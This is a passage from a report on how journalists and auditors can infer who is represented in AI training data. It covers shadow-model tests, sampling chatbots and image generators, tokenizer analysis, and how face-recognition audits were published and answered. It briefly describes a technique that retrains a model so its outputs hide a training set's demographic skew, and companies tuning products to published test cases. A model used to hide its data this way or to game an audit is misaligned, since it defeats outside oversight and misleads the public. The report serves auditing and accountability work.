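Suri and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that error rates alone would do as well. They also tried a simpler test from *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), which compares a model's accuracy with a threshold set from the auditor's own models. On the same census task, the test did no better than guessing at distinguishing training data with 50% women from training data with 20%. The test does not use the gap between groups, so the rough calculation from Juarez and colleagues' averages could still hold, but it would need to be tested.

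### What the auditor has to assume

Both tests assume that the auditor can imitate the company's training. Juarez and colleagues think an auditor can learn the algorithm from patents, white papers and other company documents, or work it out by querying the model. A wrong guess reduces accuracy. Suri and colleagues tried different combinations of algorithms on the census data and got an average accuracy of 86.9% when the auditor's models were about as complex as the company's, but only 72.7% when they were not. When the company used a small neural network and the auditor used a linear model, accuracy fell to 57%.

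The method also works better on some algorithms than on others, even if the auditor knows which one the company used. When Juarez and colleagues compared the seven algorithms in cases where a group was completely excluded from the training data, the AUC ranged from 89% for gradient boosting to 43% for a single decision tree.

The choice of algorithm can also determine whether there is an error gap. In *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, Naidu (2026) trained a small neural network only on the men in the 2018 census data for California. Its accuracy differed by 14.3 percentage points between men and women. Juarez and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted model only on men from the same source, and its gap was 0.3 points.

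The auditor also needs a lot of data, though less than the company. Juarez and colleagues repeated a face test, giving the auditor less data each time. With an eighth of the original amount, the AUC was still 98%. With a sixteenth, it was 79%, and the control runs varied so much that the threshold detected only 8% of the skewed models. If the same ratio applied to a product trained on ten million photographs, the auditor would need more than a million.

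The meaning of a positive result depends on the reference population. The experiments used groups of roughly equal size, so a positive result in the warfarin test means that the data contained far fewer Asian than White patients. That would be true of most US hospitals and need not be anyone's fault. An auditor could use census shares as the reference instead, but Juarez and colleagues did not test the method on groups that make up only a few per cent of the population, so it is unclear how well it would detect their absence.

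The population bias that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe can affect this audit too. If the auditor's Asian patients come from a different country than the company's, the shadow models may differ from the product for reasons unrelated to how many Asian patients the company included.

An alarm also does not identify the fault with certainty, because it shows only that the model is unlikely to have been trained on data from the reference population with the assumed algorithm. If the company had enough Asian patients but recorded their doses badly, its model would probably do worse than the shadow model for that group alone, just as it would if the company had too few of them. Ceccon and colleagues' results suggest that bad labels are at least as plausible a cause of an error gap as scarcity, so the auditor should train some shadow models on balanced data with corrupted labels and check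 whether the audit can distinguish them from models trained on too few people from the group.

Finally, the company may have changed the model after its initial training. Naidu took models trained on one group and trained them further on a sample from the other, with a penalty for unequal error rates. The accuracy gap between men and women on the census data fell from 14.3 points to 2.5, which is too small for a simple test based on that gap to detect. Naidu did not try tests that use shadow models. Failing to detect under-representation would not be very misleading here, because the company would by then have trained the model on both groups.

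A company can also balance its data by discarding examples from the larger group. In Suri and colleagues' experiments, this made the original shares almost undetectable, but it also meant that the model learned from balanced data. Copying examples from the smaller group is more of a problem for an auditor, because it equalizes the shares without adding any new people to the data.

### Skewed outcomes within a group

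A different method is to look for training data that misrepresent what happens to people in a group. In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (2023), Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues study cases where too many of a group's examples have a particular outcome. For instance, police may stop and search so many people in one neighbourhood that its residents seem more likely to commit crimes than they are.

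They describe the distortion by a number Δ, which multiplies the odds of the outcome. If the true probability is p, the probability in the training data is

Δp / (Δp + 1 − p).

With Δ = 2, a group in which 40% of people reoffend would appear to have a reoffending rate of 57%. A model that learns from these data will overestimate the group's risk. The auditor compares the model's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes and uses an algorithm called Bias Scan to search for the group whose risk the model most overestimates. The search includes groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as White women. Ravishankar and colleagues proved that the scan will detect any Δ above 1, given enough data and a model flexible enough to learn the distortion.

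They tested this on ProPublica's COMPAS data by giving extra weight to White women who had reoffended. The scan identified the affected group well when the model was a random forest, but poorly when it was a simple logistic regression. The regression could not treat White women as a separate case, so it spread the distortion over all women and all White people. Adding a term for White women fixed this.

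The method needs no shadow models, but it requires predicted probabilities and real outcomes. It also detects a different fault from the one Juarez and colleagues look for. Ravishankar and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where a group is scarce but its remaining members are typical. A model that has learned well from such data would still predict the right probabilities, so the scan would detect nothing. An auditor with access to outcomes can run both tests, since a company's data might have either fault.

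### Whether a newsroom could run it

A newsroom could do the computing with a technically skilled partner, such as a university group. Juarez and colleagues trained their face and medical models on single consumer graphics cards. Each control run requires two new models, so 500 runs would require 1,000. Training that many is feasible for a credit scorer or a parole tool that works from a table of records.

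Getting data is a bigger obstacle, because the auditor needs the correct answer and the demographic group for every person. Each portion of the data in Juarez and colleagues' experiments contained between 600 and 44,000 examples. Public records could supply such data for a tool like COMPAS, but generally not for hiring software.

Most newsrooms cannot build shadow models of a commercial face matcher or speech recogniser, because the training sets are too large to imitate and the auditor would have to guess the algorithm. Shadow models are impractical for large language models for the same reasons.

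Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, tested a method that does not use shadow models. They measured how strongly the numbers that an embedding model outputs for related photographs or texts depend on each other, which can reveal whether the training set included that kind of data at all. The method worked even with new examples of that kind, though much better with the actual training examples. But it does not estimate a group's share of the training data, and many products do not return the numbers it needs.

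Before querying a product, a newsroom should test the whole procedure on its own models, including some trained on 0%, 10% and 20% of the group and some trained with a different algorithm from the shadow models. If the audit misses a shortage the newsroom created, it is unlikely to detect one in the company's training data. If it detects those shortages and then flags the product under several plausible algorithms, the newsroom can reasonably report that the product behaves more like a model trained on very few people from the group than like one trained on balanced data. It should also publish the false-alarm rate and ask the company how many people from the group were in the training data.

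## Inferring the make-up of training data from generative models

Developers train a commercial chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a collection far too large for an auditor to reproduce. The developer or a customer may then fine-tune it on a smaller set, such as a hospital's conversations with patients. Developers usually also train the model to give answers that people prefer. The mix of people represented in the data can differ at every stage, so an auditor has to specify which stage a finding concerns.

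Unlike a classifier, which only labels the cases an auditor sends, a generative model can produce cases of its own. If a model was trained on conversations with patients, an auditor can have it generate patients and count how many are women, as a clue to the make-up of the training data.

### Counting the patients a chatbot invents

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested this idea with a benchmark called PropInfer. They used ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations in which a patient describes a problem and a doctor replies. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each patient's sex, and its labels matched a human's in all 100 conversations the researchers checked. They then fine-tuned three small open models, Llama 1, Llama 3 and Pythia, on training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women.

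They fine-tuned each model in two ways. In "chat-completion" mode, the model learns to predict the whole conversation, including the patient's message. In "question-answering" mode, it learns only to write the doctor's reply. The difference matters because patients usually reveal their sex in their own message, for example by mentioning a pregnancy.

The simpler way to estimate the share of women in the training data needs only black-box access. The auditor gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and lets it continue. Huang and colleagues generated 2,000 texts from each of three openings, had GPT-4o label them, and calculated the share of women among the patients whose sex was clear.

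The other method uses word frequencies in shadow models, which are feasible here because the auditor only has to imitate the fine-tuning. The auditor needs similar conversations and must know the original model, the fine-tuning method and the size of the training set. Huang and colleagues trained five or six shadow models at each of seven shares of women, from 20% to 80%. They measured how often each word appeared in the models' texts and fitted a formula that predicts the share of women from the frequencies of the most informative words. For example, "his" might appear in 20% of texts from shadow models trained on 30% women, and in 12% of texts from those trained on 70% women. If it appears in 16% of the audited model's texts, that model's training data probably contained about 50% women.

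The table shows the average error in percentage points over the three true shares.

| Model | Chat-completion: generated samples | Chat-completion: word frequencies | Question-answering: generated samples | Question-answering: word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |

An auditor who always guessed 50% would be wrong by 13.3 points on average. In chat-completion mode, both methods easily beat that guess, and counting samples was more accurate than using word frequencies. In question-answering mode, counting samples was less accurate than guessing. Word frequencies did better, but for Pythia they barely beat the guess. Asking the two Llama models for the share of women was no better than guessing overall, and Pythia gave no answer.

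Fine-tuning a model only on doctors' replies should do little to change the patients it invents. Before fine-tuning, 64% of the patients that Llama 1 invented were women. When only 30% of the real patients were women, the estimate from samples was 37 percentage points too high, at about 67%, so it mostly reflected the original model. Word frequencies work better for models fine-tuned this way because the replies contain some clues, such as "ovaries", which the auditor can use shadow models to interpret.

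This also makes it important to know the original model. When the researchers used shadow models based on Llama 3 to audit Llama 1 in question-answering mode, the error at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 percentage points to 20, the same error as always guessing 50%. In chat-completion mode, using the wrong original model made little difference.

Huang and colleagues also used the sampling method and 50,000 conversations to estimate how many patients had certain medical concerns. The table gives the errors for Llama 3, the most accurate of the three models overall.

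| Concern | True share | Error, chat-completion | Error, question-answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 5.1% | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Digestive disorders | 12.7% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Childbirth | 10.6% | 4.6 points | 7.7 points |

Sampling worked in both modes for mental and digestive disorders, probably because doctors discuss the diagnosis in their replies. It did badly on childbirth, which Llama 3 mentioned in only 0.3% of its texts before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that safety training discouraged the topic, but Llama 1 and Pythia, which cannot follow instructions without extra training, also rarely mentioned it. Whatever the reason, an auditor could wrongly conclude that a company had left out a group when the original model rarely writes about that group.

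Sampling takes little computing, since 1,000 texts in chat-completion mode were enough to bring the average error below 4 points for all three models. The word-frequency method takes much more. Fine-tuning one shadow model took up to three hours on two graphics cards, and generating the texts for all the shadow models would take a single card roughly 200 to 600 hours. A university group could manage that for models of this size, about seven or eight billion parameters.

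### Later training can hide the answer

The PropInfer team later developed a way for companies to defeat both methods. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) took models fine-tuned on data that was 30%, 50% or 70% about women and trained them further to write about women half the time. If fewer than half of the texts a model generated were about women, they marked the ones about women as preferred and trained the model to write more like them. If more than half were, they did the reverse.

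In chat-completion mode, the extra training raised the sampling method's error from 3.5 points to 17.4, worse than always guessing 50%. The models' medical answers stayed about as good as before. The word-frequency method's error rose less, from 3.3 points to 6.9, because the extra training did not remove every link between particular words and the original share of women.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could use their technique to hide demographic bias in its training data. A company could also hide such bias unintentionally, for example by training a chatbot to write about women and men equally often. An auditor who finds that 50% of the people in the chatbot's output are women cannot tell whether the fine-tuning data were balanced or the company corrected the output afterwards.

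The temperature setting, which affects how random a model's answers are, can also change the estimate. In a separate test of a Llama 3 model whose training data was 30% women, the 2025 study's estimate of that share was 36% at the normal temperature of 1, 20% at 0.5 and 46% at 3.5. An auditor of a commercial chatbot may not know which temperature the company uses.

### Image generators

Researchers had already used sampling on image generators. *PriSampler* (2023) describes the procedure for diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing random noise. The auditor generates many images, labels the sex or race of each person shown with a classifier, and uses each group's share of the images to estimate its share of the training data.

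The auditor needs to correct for the classifier's mistakes. If 20% of the generated faces are women and the classifier mislabels 10% of each sex, it will label 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the faces as women. An auditor who has measured these error rates can recover the true figure as (0.26 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 20%.

That correction gives the share of women in the output, not in the training data. *QuanText* (2026) notes that methods of this kind assume the two match. *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models* (2024) found that the estimates were more accurate for diffusion models than for two older types of generator. One of the older generators had "collapsed" into repeating itself, and 80% of its images showed the digit 0, although zeros made up only half of its training data. A developer can also deliberately conceal the shares in the training data by steering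 how a diffusion model generates images, which the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes as a defence against property inference.

Commercial products add further difficulties, because a customer usually has to describe the picture they want, and the description affects who appears in it. The company can also add hidden instructions. Suppose 20% of the doctors in a generator's training photographs are women, and the generator reproduces that share. If the company adds the word "female" to half of all requests for a doctor, 60% of the pictures will show women. An auditor who does not know about the added word might conclude that women were over-represented in the training data. A filter that blocks some finished pictures could also distort the count.

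The same problems affect chatbots. A hidden prompt may instruct the model to vary the people it describes, and many chatbots would reply to "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" instead of continuing as the patient.

### Estimating pretraining data from generated text

In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) estimated the mix of text in a model's pretraining data from samples of its output. They generated text with neutral prompts, sorted it with a classifier into categories such as web pages, books and computer code, and corrected for the categories the classifier tends to confuse. They tested the method on open models whose developers had published the true mix.

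With six broad categories, the estimated and true mixes overlapped by 94% to 95% for three of four models. Web pages made up 81% of the data for one of these models, OLMo-1B, so guessing that everything was web pages would have scored 81%, which makes the method's result less impressive. The method did badly on that model's small categories. It estimated academic papers at 0.09% when their true share was 2.3%, and a question-and-answer site at 0.08% when its true share was 2.9%. Errors like these would be serious in an audit of a minority group.

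The overlap also depended on the prompts, falling from 94% to 23% when Luo and colleagues asked OLMo-1B for explanatory text. They warn that later training may distort the estimates too. *WARP* (2026) avoids sampling by working from a fine-tuned model's parameters, but commercial developers usually keep those secret.

### What a tokenizer reveals about languages

Auditors can avoid the effects of later training by studying the tokenizer, the part of a language model that splits text into units called tokens. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* that many companies publish their tokenizers because they charge customers by the token.

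Most developers build the tokenizer with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes (one byte is one letter in English), merges the most common adjacent pair in a collection of text into a token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The tokenizer keeps the merges in order. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) realised in *Data Mixture Inference* that this order reveals the mix of languages in the collection.

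In an invented example, a developer builds a tokenizer from English and French text. The auditor counts how often three pairs of letters occur in samples of each language.

| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs in English | Per 1,000 pairs in French |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 2 |
| e + s | 12 | 24 |
| i + n | 22 | 8 |

The tokenizer merged "th" first, then "es", then "in". Let α be the share of English. Because "th" came before "es", it must have been at least as common in the mixed text:

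30α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 12α + 24(1 − α), so α ≥ 55%.

Because "es" came before "in",

12α + 24(1 − α) ≥ 22α + 8(1 − α), so α ≤ 61.5%.

Just two comparisons show that between 55% and 61.5% of the text was English. A real tokenizer has thousands of merges, and the auditor can compare each one with every pair it was chosen over. The auditor's samples never match the developer's text exactly, so some of the inequalities conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a computer to find the shares that violate them least.

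The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, their published results imply a typical error of about 0.015 percentage points per language, compared with about 12 for random guessing. The error was higher, at about 1.3 points, for five types of mostly English text, such as books and web pages, because these share much of their vocabulary. When the researchers compared tokenizers built from web pages with samples from Wikipedia, the error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points. This test is more realistic, since an auditor rarely knows where a company got its text.

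Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. The table shows their estimates for five of them.

| Tokenizer | English | Computer code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Claude 1 and 2 (Anthropic) | 39% | 58% | 4% |
| Gemma (Google) | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral NeMo | 35% | 18% | 47% |

The estimates for individual languages need more caution. Swahili's estimated share rounds to 0.0% in all ten tokenizers, but the researchers had only one megabyte of Swahili for comparison. They put Chinese at 0.8% of GPT-4o's tokenizer data. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that more than 40% of the long Chinese tokens in the same vocabulary refer to pornography or online gambling, and estimates that pages related to one such phrase made up around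 0.5% of the training data. The two estimates may measure different things, but it would be surprising if pages related to one phrase made up more than half of the Chinese text.

A tokenizer's training data can also differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for the first Llama model, but Hayase and colleagues estimate that they made up 23% of its tokenizer's data. Tong and colleagues list this tokenizer among those trained on the model's pretraining data. Both accounts could be right if Meta used the same collection for the tokenizer and the model but in different proportions. Companies also reuse tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so they can't be used to infer the make-up of Meta's data.

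Newer work has refined the method but has not established what current commercial models were trained on. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate how common each token was from its position in the vocabulary. When they tested this on SmolLM, an open model with public training data, their average relative error across its three types of text was about 6%, compared with 9% for Hayase and colleagues' method. They could not check any estimates for ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen because the developers have not released their data, although several of the researchers work on Qwen. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (October 2026) still relied on the 2024 estimates for GPT-4o and Mistral NeMo.

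Tong and colleagues instead test whether a developer used a particular collection of text to build a tokenizer. They compare that tokenizer's vocabulary with those of tokenizers they trained with and without the collection. Their best method had an AUC of 77% on a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. An auditor could try this with a collection of writing by a particular group, but a positive result would not give the group's share of the data.

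### What an auditor can claim today

If a company has published its tokenizer, an auditor can estimate how much of the text used to train it was in each major language. For example, an auditor could report that Hindi made up about 1.4% of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer. To apply that estimate to the model's training data, the auditor would need evidence that OpenAI used the same mix of languages for both.

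Whether 1.4% is too little depends on what it is compared with. Hindi made up about 2% of the tokenizer's text, excluding computer code, and about 0.6% of the web text that Hayase and colleagues used for comparison. It was therefore over-represented relative to that web text, but under-represented relative to Hindi speakers' share of the world's population. These shares are measured in bytes, and a Hindi letter takes three bytes while an English letter takes one, so Hindi's share of letters was smaller still.

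Language is only a rough proxy for demographic group. For instance, an estimate of how much training text was in English does not show how much was in African American English. Hayase and colleagues did not test dialects, which would probably be harder to separate than languages because dialects share so much vocabulary.

An auditor can estimate a demographic group's share of the fine-tuning data only if the product can be prompted to write as the people in its data, the auditor knows which open model the company started from, and there is good reason to think that no later training or hidden prompt changed the output. Most commercial chatbots do not meet these conditions. As with a classifier, the auditor should first test the method on models trained on known shares of the group.

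None of these methods has produced a reliable estimate of the share of women or of an ethnic group in a commercial model's pretraining data, so an auditor should not publish one. The share is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the people who wrote the text or the people it describes. The auditor can still report what the product does, whatever the company trained it on. An example would be a finding that 90% of the doctors it draws are men.

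## Publishing the findings, and what companies did next

Auditors who find a gap usually show the company their results before publishing them, because the company may spot a mistake or start fixing the problem. The best-documented case is *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's test of three products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. All three companies released more accurate versions after it was published. This is the main evidence that publicly naming companies works, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the publicity.

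### Notice and time to reply

The release borrowed from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which security researchers tell a company about a flaw, give it time to respond and then publish. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) evaluated the release's effects. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ received the paper on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies 52 days later, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside the originals. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has since published a report on what people who look for algorithmic harms can learn from security disclosure.

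The company needs time to check the results, usually two to four weeks, but the auditor need not wait for a new product. Security researchers have a reason to wait for a repair, because publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, but publishing an error gap rarely helps anyone do harm. Customers also keep using the product while the auditor waits. After the first notice, IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft took 189 and Face++ took 190.

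The auditor's notice to the company should include enough detail for the company to check the finding: the product version, the test dates, the counts of right and wrong answers for each group, and a few failed cases that the company can run itself. It should also ask questions, such as which version most customers use and how many people from the worse-served group were in the training data. If the company replies that it has already fixed the problem, the auditor can test the new version and publish both results. A lawyer should read the notice before it is sent, because the company may respond with a legal threat.

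### What to publish and what to hold back

Other people need enough detail to repeat the test, including the prompts and settings, how the auditor assigned people to groups, and every comparison planned in advance. They don't need the participants' personal data, so the auditor can instead publish counts and instructions for building a similar test set. Even without a name, a face or a voice can identify someone, and so can a table that lists the only two people of one ethnicity in a small town.

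Publishing all the test cases lets the company train on them. To prevent this, an auditor can split the cases at random before the test, publish half and keep the rest for a re-test. Suppose a product gets 20% of cases wrong for one group, and each half contains 200 people from that group. After an update, the error rate is 5% on the published half and 17% on the other. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 18, so the company has mostly fixed the published cases. New cases are still a safer check, since the company received both halves as queries during the first test.

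The wording also has to fit the evidence, because a company will answer the weakest sentence in a report and ignore the rest.

| What the auditor found | Wording the evidence supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates of 5% and 10% on a set of recordings | "Made twice as many errors for group B on these recordings in May" | "Fails group B's customers twice as often" |
| Lower scores for the same résumé under some names | "Scored identical résumés lower under these names" | "Rejects qualified Black applicants" |
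| An alarm from a test of the training data | "Behaves like a model trained on very few people from group B" | "The company left group B out" |
| No significant gap | "Any gap is probably smaller than four points" | "The product is unbiased" |

### The re-test of the named companies

On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the parliamentarians' portraits through the three products again. They added Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to police, and Kairos, a smaller company that had responded publicly to the first study. The table shows how often each product got the person's sex wrong.

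| Product | Everyone, May 2017 | Everyone, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit improved most for the group they had served worst. None of them became less accurate overall, which suggests that a company can narrow a gap without sacrificing accuracy. Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but had gaps about as large as those the first audit had found at the other companies.

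Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit motivated the companies to act. They think naming several competitors at once helped, since a company that did nothing would look worse when its rivals improved. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that it had at least some influence on them.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had run the portraits through their products in 2017, so those products may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also chose the two companies for particular reasons, and Kairos had read about the first audit, so the publicity had reached it too. Face recognition was improving quickly everywhere in those years. Chance is a less likely explanation, because a fall in the error rate from 34.5% to 4.1% among 271 women is far too large.

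A smaller problem is that the researchers left a portrait out of the error rate if a product found no face in it. A new version that missed more of the difficult faces would therefore have seemed more accurate. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a re-test should report undetected faces for each group.

A stronger study would secretly test twelve companies, publish the results for six chosen at random, and then test all twelve again. This design would still not separate the effect of private notice from the effect of press coverage. Nobody seems to have run such a study, possibly because the researchers would have to withhold evidence of harm from customers of the six companies whose results were not published.

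### Repairs that miss the problem

A company can respond to an audit by fixing little beyond what the auditor measured. No company had been given the parliamentarians' photographs before the re-test, but the original paper named the parliaments, so a company could have collected the same portraits and tuned its product to them. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this possibility and recommend testing on a different set of faces.

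A company's fix can also cause harm. IBM responded to the audit partly by building a dataset, Diversity in Faces, from photographs that people had posted on Flickr without agreeing to appear in a face recognition dataset. An auditor who recommends more varied training data should therefore add that the company needs consent to collect it.

Some companies withdraw the product or restrict its use. In June 2020, after large protests in the US over racial injustice, IBM left the face recognition market and shut down its service. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law governed the technology. Two years of criticism from researchers and civil rights groups had contributed to these decisions, but the timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. Withdrawal protects people from that product, but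 it also prevents a re-test, and customers may move to a supplier that nobody has audited.

A company that wants to keep selling its model can make the next audit harder by closing the auditor's account or hiding a setting that the result depends on.

### Amazon's objection

Amazon disputed the re-test, saying that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching faces, which is what police used its product for. It also said it advised police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence. The choice of confidence threshold had already been disputed earlier in 2018, when the ACLU used Amazon's default setting of 80% to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs and got 28 false matches.

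Amazon was right that guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching faces, so a 31.4% error rate in guessing women's sex does not establish how often the company's face matcher would pick out the wrong woman. The result was still a reason to test the matcher, because Amazon had sold a face product with a very large accuracy gap that it had either not noticed or not fixed.

The point about thresholds is also partly right, because a product that answers only when it is confident will make fewer mistakes. But it will leave more cases unanswered. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the *Gender Shades* test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers given with more than 99% confidence.

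An invented example shows what such a figure can leave out. A product gets 17 of 100 darker-skinned women wrong. With a 99% threshold, it answers for only 58 of them and gets two wrong. Its error rate falls from 17% to 3.4%, but it gives the right answer for 56 women instead of 83. The auditor should publish the results at both the default setting and the one the company recommends, along with the share of each group that gets no answer.

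A recommended setting protects people only if customers use it. British police tried a stricter threshold on their own face-matching system and abandoned it within about a month.

### Face matching in government tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the task that Amazon said mattered, and in 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms from a majority of the industry. One part of the test was one-to-one matching, in which the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at an automated passport gate. False positive rates were 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for White faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates.

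Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have this gap between Asian and White faces. That fits the theory that the make-up of the training data matters, but NIST could not confirm this because it had not seen the developers' data.

Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences between groups persisted in NIST's September 2026 results, although the ranking of the best algorithms had changed. For the top system in March 2025, the false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, attributes this figure to the Federation of American Scientists on its page *Facial recognition technology* (2026).

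The ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups can be very large even when errors are rare. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800. The women's rate would hardly matter for unlocking a phone, but it could produce many false matches in a search of millions of photographs.

Developers choose whether to take part in NIST's testing programme and which version to submit, which may be one that few customers use. Amazon did not submit its product for the 2019 study. Biometric Update reports that NIST's results had shown improvement in Cognitec's software since 2020 and that the company had reached version 5.9. But British police were still searching with version 5.5, from 2020.

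NIST's programme has strengths that outsiders can't easily match. It has millions of photographs, and developers never see the test images, so they can't train on them. Its results show what the industry can do, but finding out how a particular police force's system performs requires testing the version that force uses, with the settings it uses.

### The British police system

The Home Office had the National Physical Laboratory test the Cognitec software that searches custody photographs. The share of searches that produced a false match rose steeply as the threshold fell.

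| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

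Whether the disparity appears to shrink or grow depends on whether it is reported as a ratio or a difference. As the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the ratio of the rate for Black women to the rate for White women falls from almost 100 to about five, but the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 57. An official defending the lower setting could truthfully say that it made the rates more equal in relative terms.

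Who appears on a list of suspects also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women were then heavily over-represented among the false top matches, making up 9% of them but about 1% of arrests. White men made up 29% of the false top matches and about 69% of arrests.

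Wilding and Boffey found that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order the next month, after forces complained about losing leads. The Home Office did not publish the laboratory's report until December 2025, about 15 months after the chiefs had been told.

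It is unclear how many useful leads the higher threshold eliminated. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of correct matches found by only seven percentage points. If police photographs were as clear as the laboratory's, most of the results that disappeared would have been false. But security camera stills are often blurred, which lowers the scores of correct matches too.

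Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office's *Summary* states that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for someone who is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. The real rates of false matches may be higher than the laboratory's at the same threshold, because the police database holds about 100 times as many photographs, giving wrong faces many more chances to score well.

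The *Summary* said the bias occurred "in a limited set of circumstances" and did not name the groups or give the rates. Those circumstances apparently included the setting the police used every day. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, was blunter, saying the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

The Home Office responded to the published findings by saying it had bought a new algorithm that could run without significant differences between groups, and it asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The police reissued their guidance. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused a different system, live face recognition, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. That system scans people as they pass a camera. A buyer can stop using a product without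 waiting for the company to repair it, so an auditor should send the findings to major customers too.

The government's main defence was that trained staff check every match and look for other evidence before anyone acts. The inspectorate's report of November 2026 undermined that defence. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on one without making enough further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted photographs that were blurred or showed several faces, which made the results less reliable.

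Police made 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. Only 14% of searches had returned a possible match under the stricter threshold, which suggests that it was not in force for most of that year.

Forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. This is only weakly reassuring, because the inspectors found that police did not always record their use of the software. Without a record, nobody can count the wrongful matches later, and a person whom the software wrongly picked out may never learn why officers came to the door.

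The inspectors also complained that no comprehensive law governs the technology. A week earlier, the government had promised such a law and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The laboratory has also tested an algorithm from another company, IDEMIA, for the Home Office, which intends to use it in a new national face-matching service.

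## What law and policy can do with evidence of under-representation

Few laws prohibit training a model on data that leave a group out. Most laws regulate what a product does to people, so an auditor who infers that a training set contained hardly any women still has to show that someone breached a legal duty. The inference can help prove a breach, but it can also be useful when no breach has been proved. A regulator might treat it as a reason to demand the data, a buyer might refuse to sign a contract without the missing demographic figures, and campaigners might use it to press the company for an answer.

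### The EU's rule on representative data

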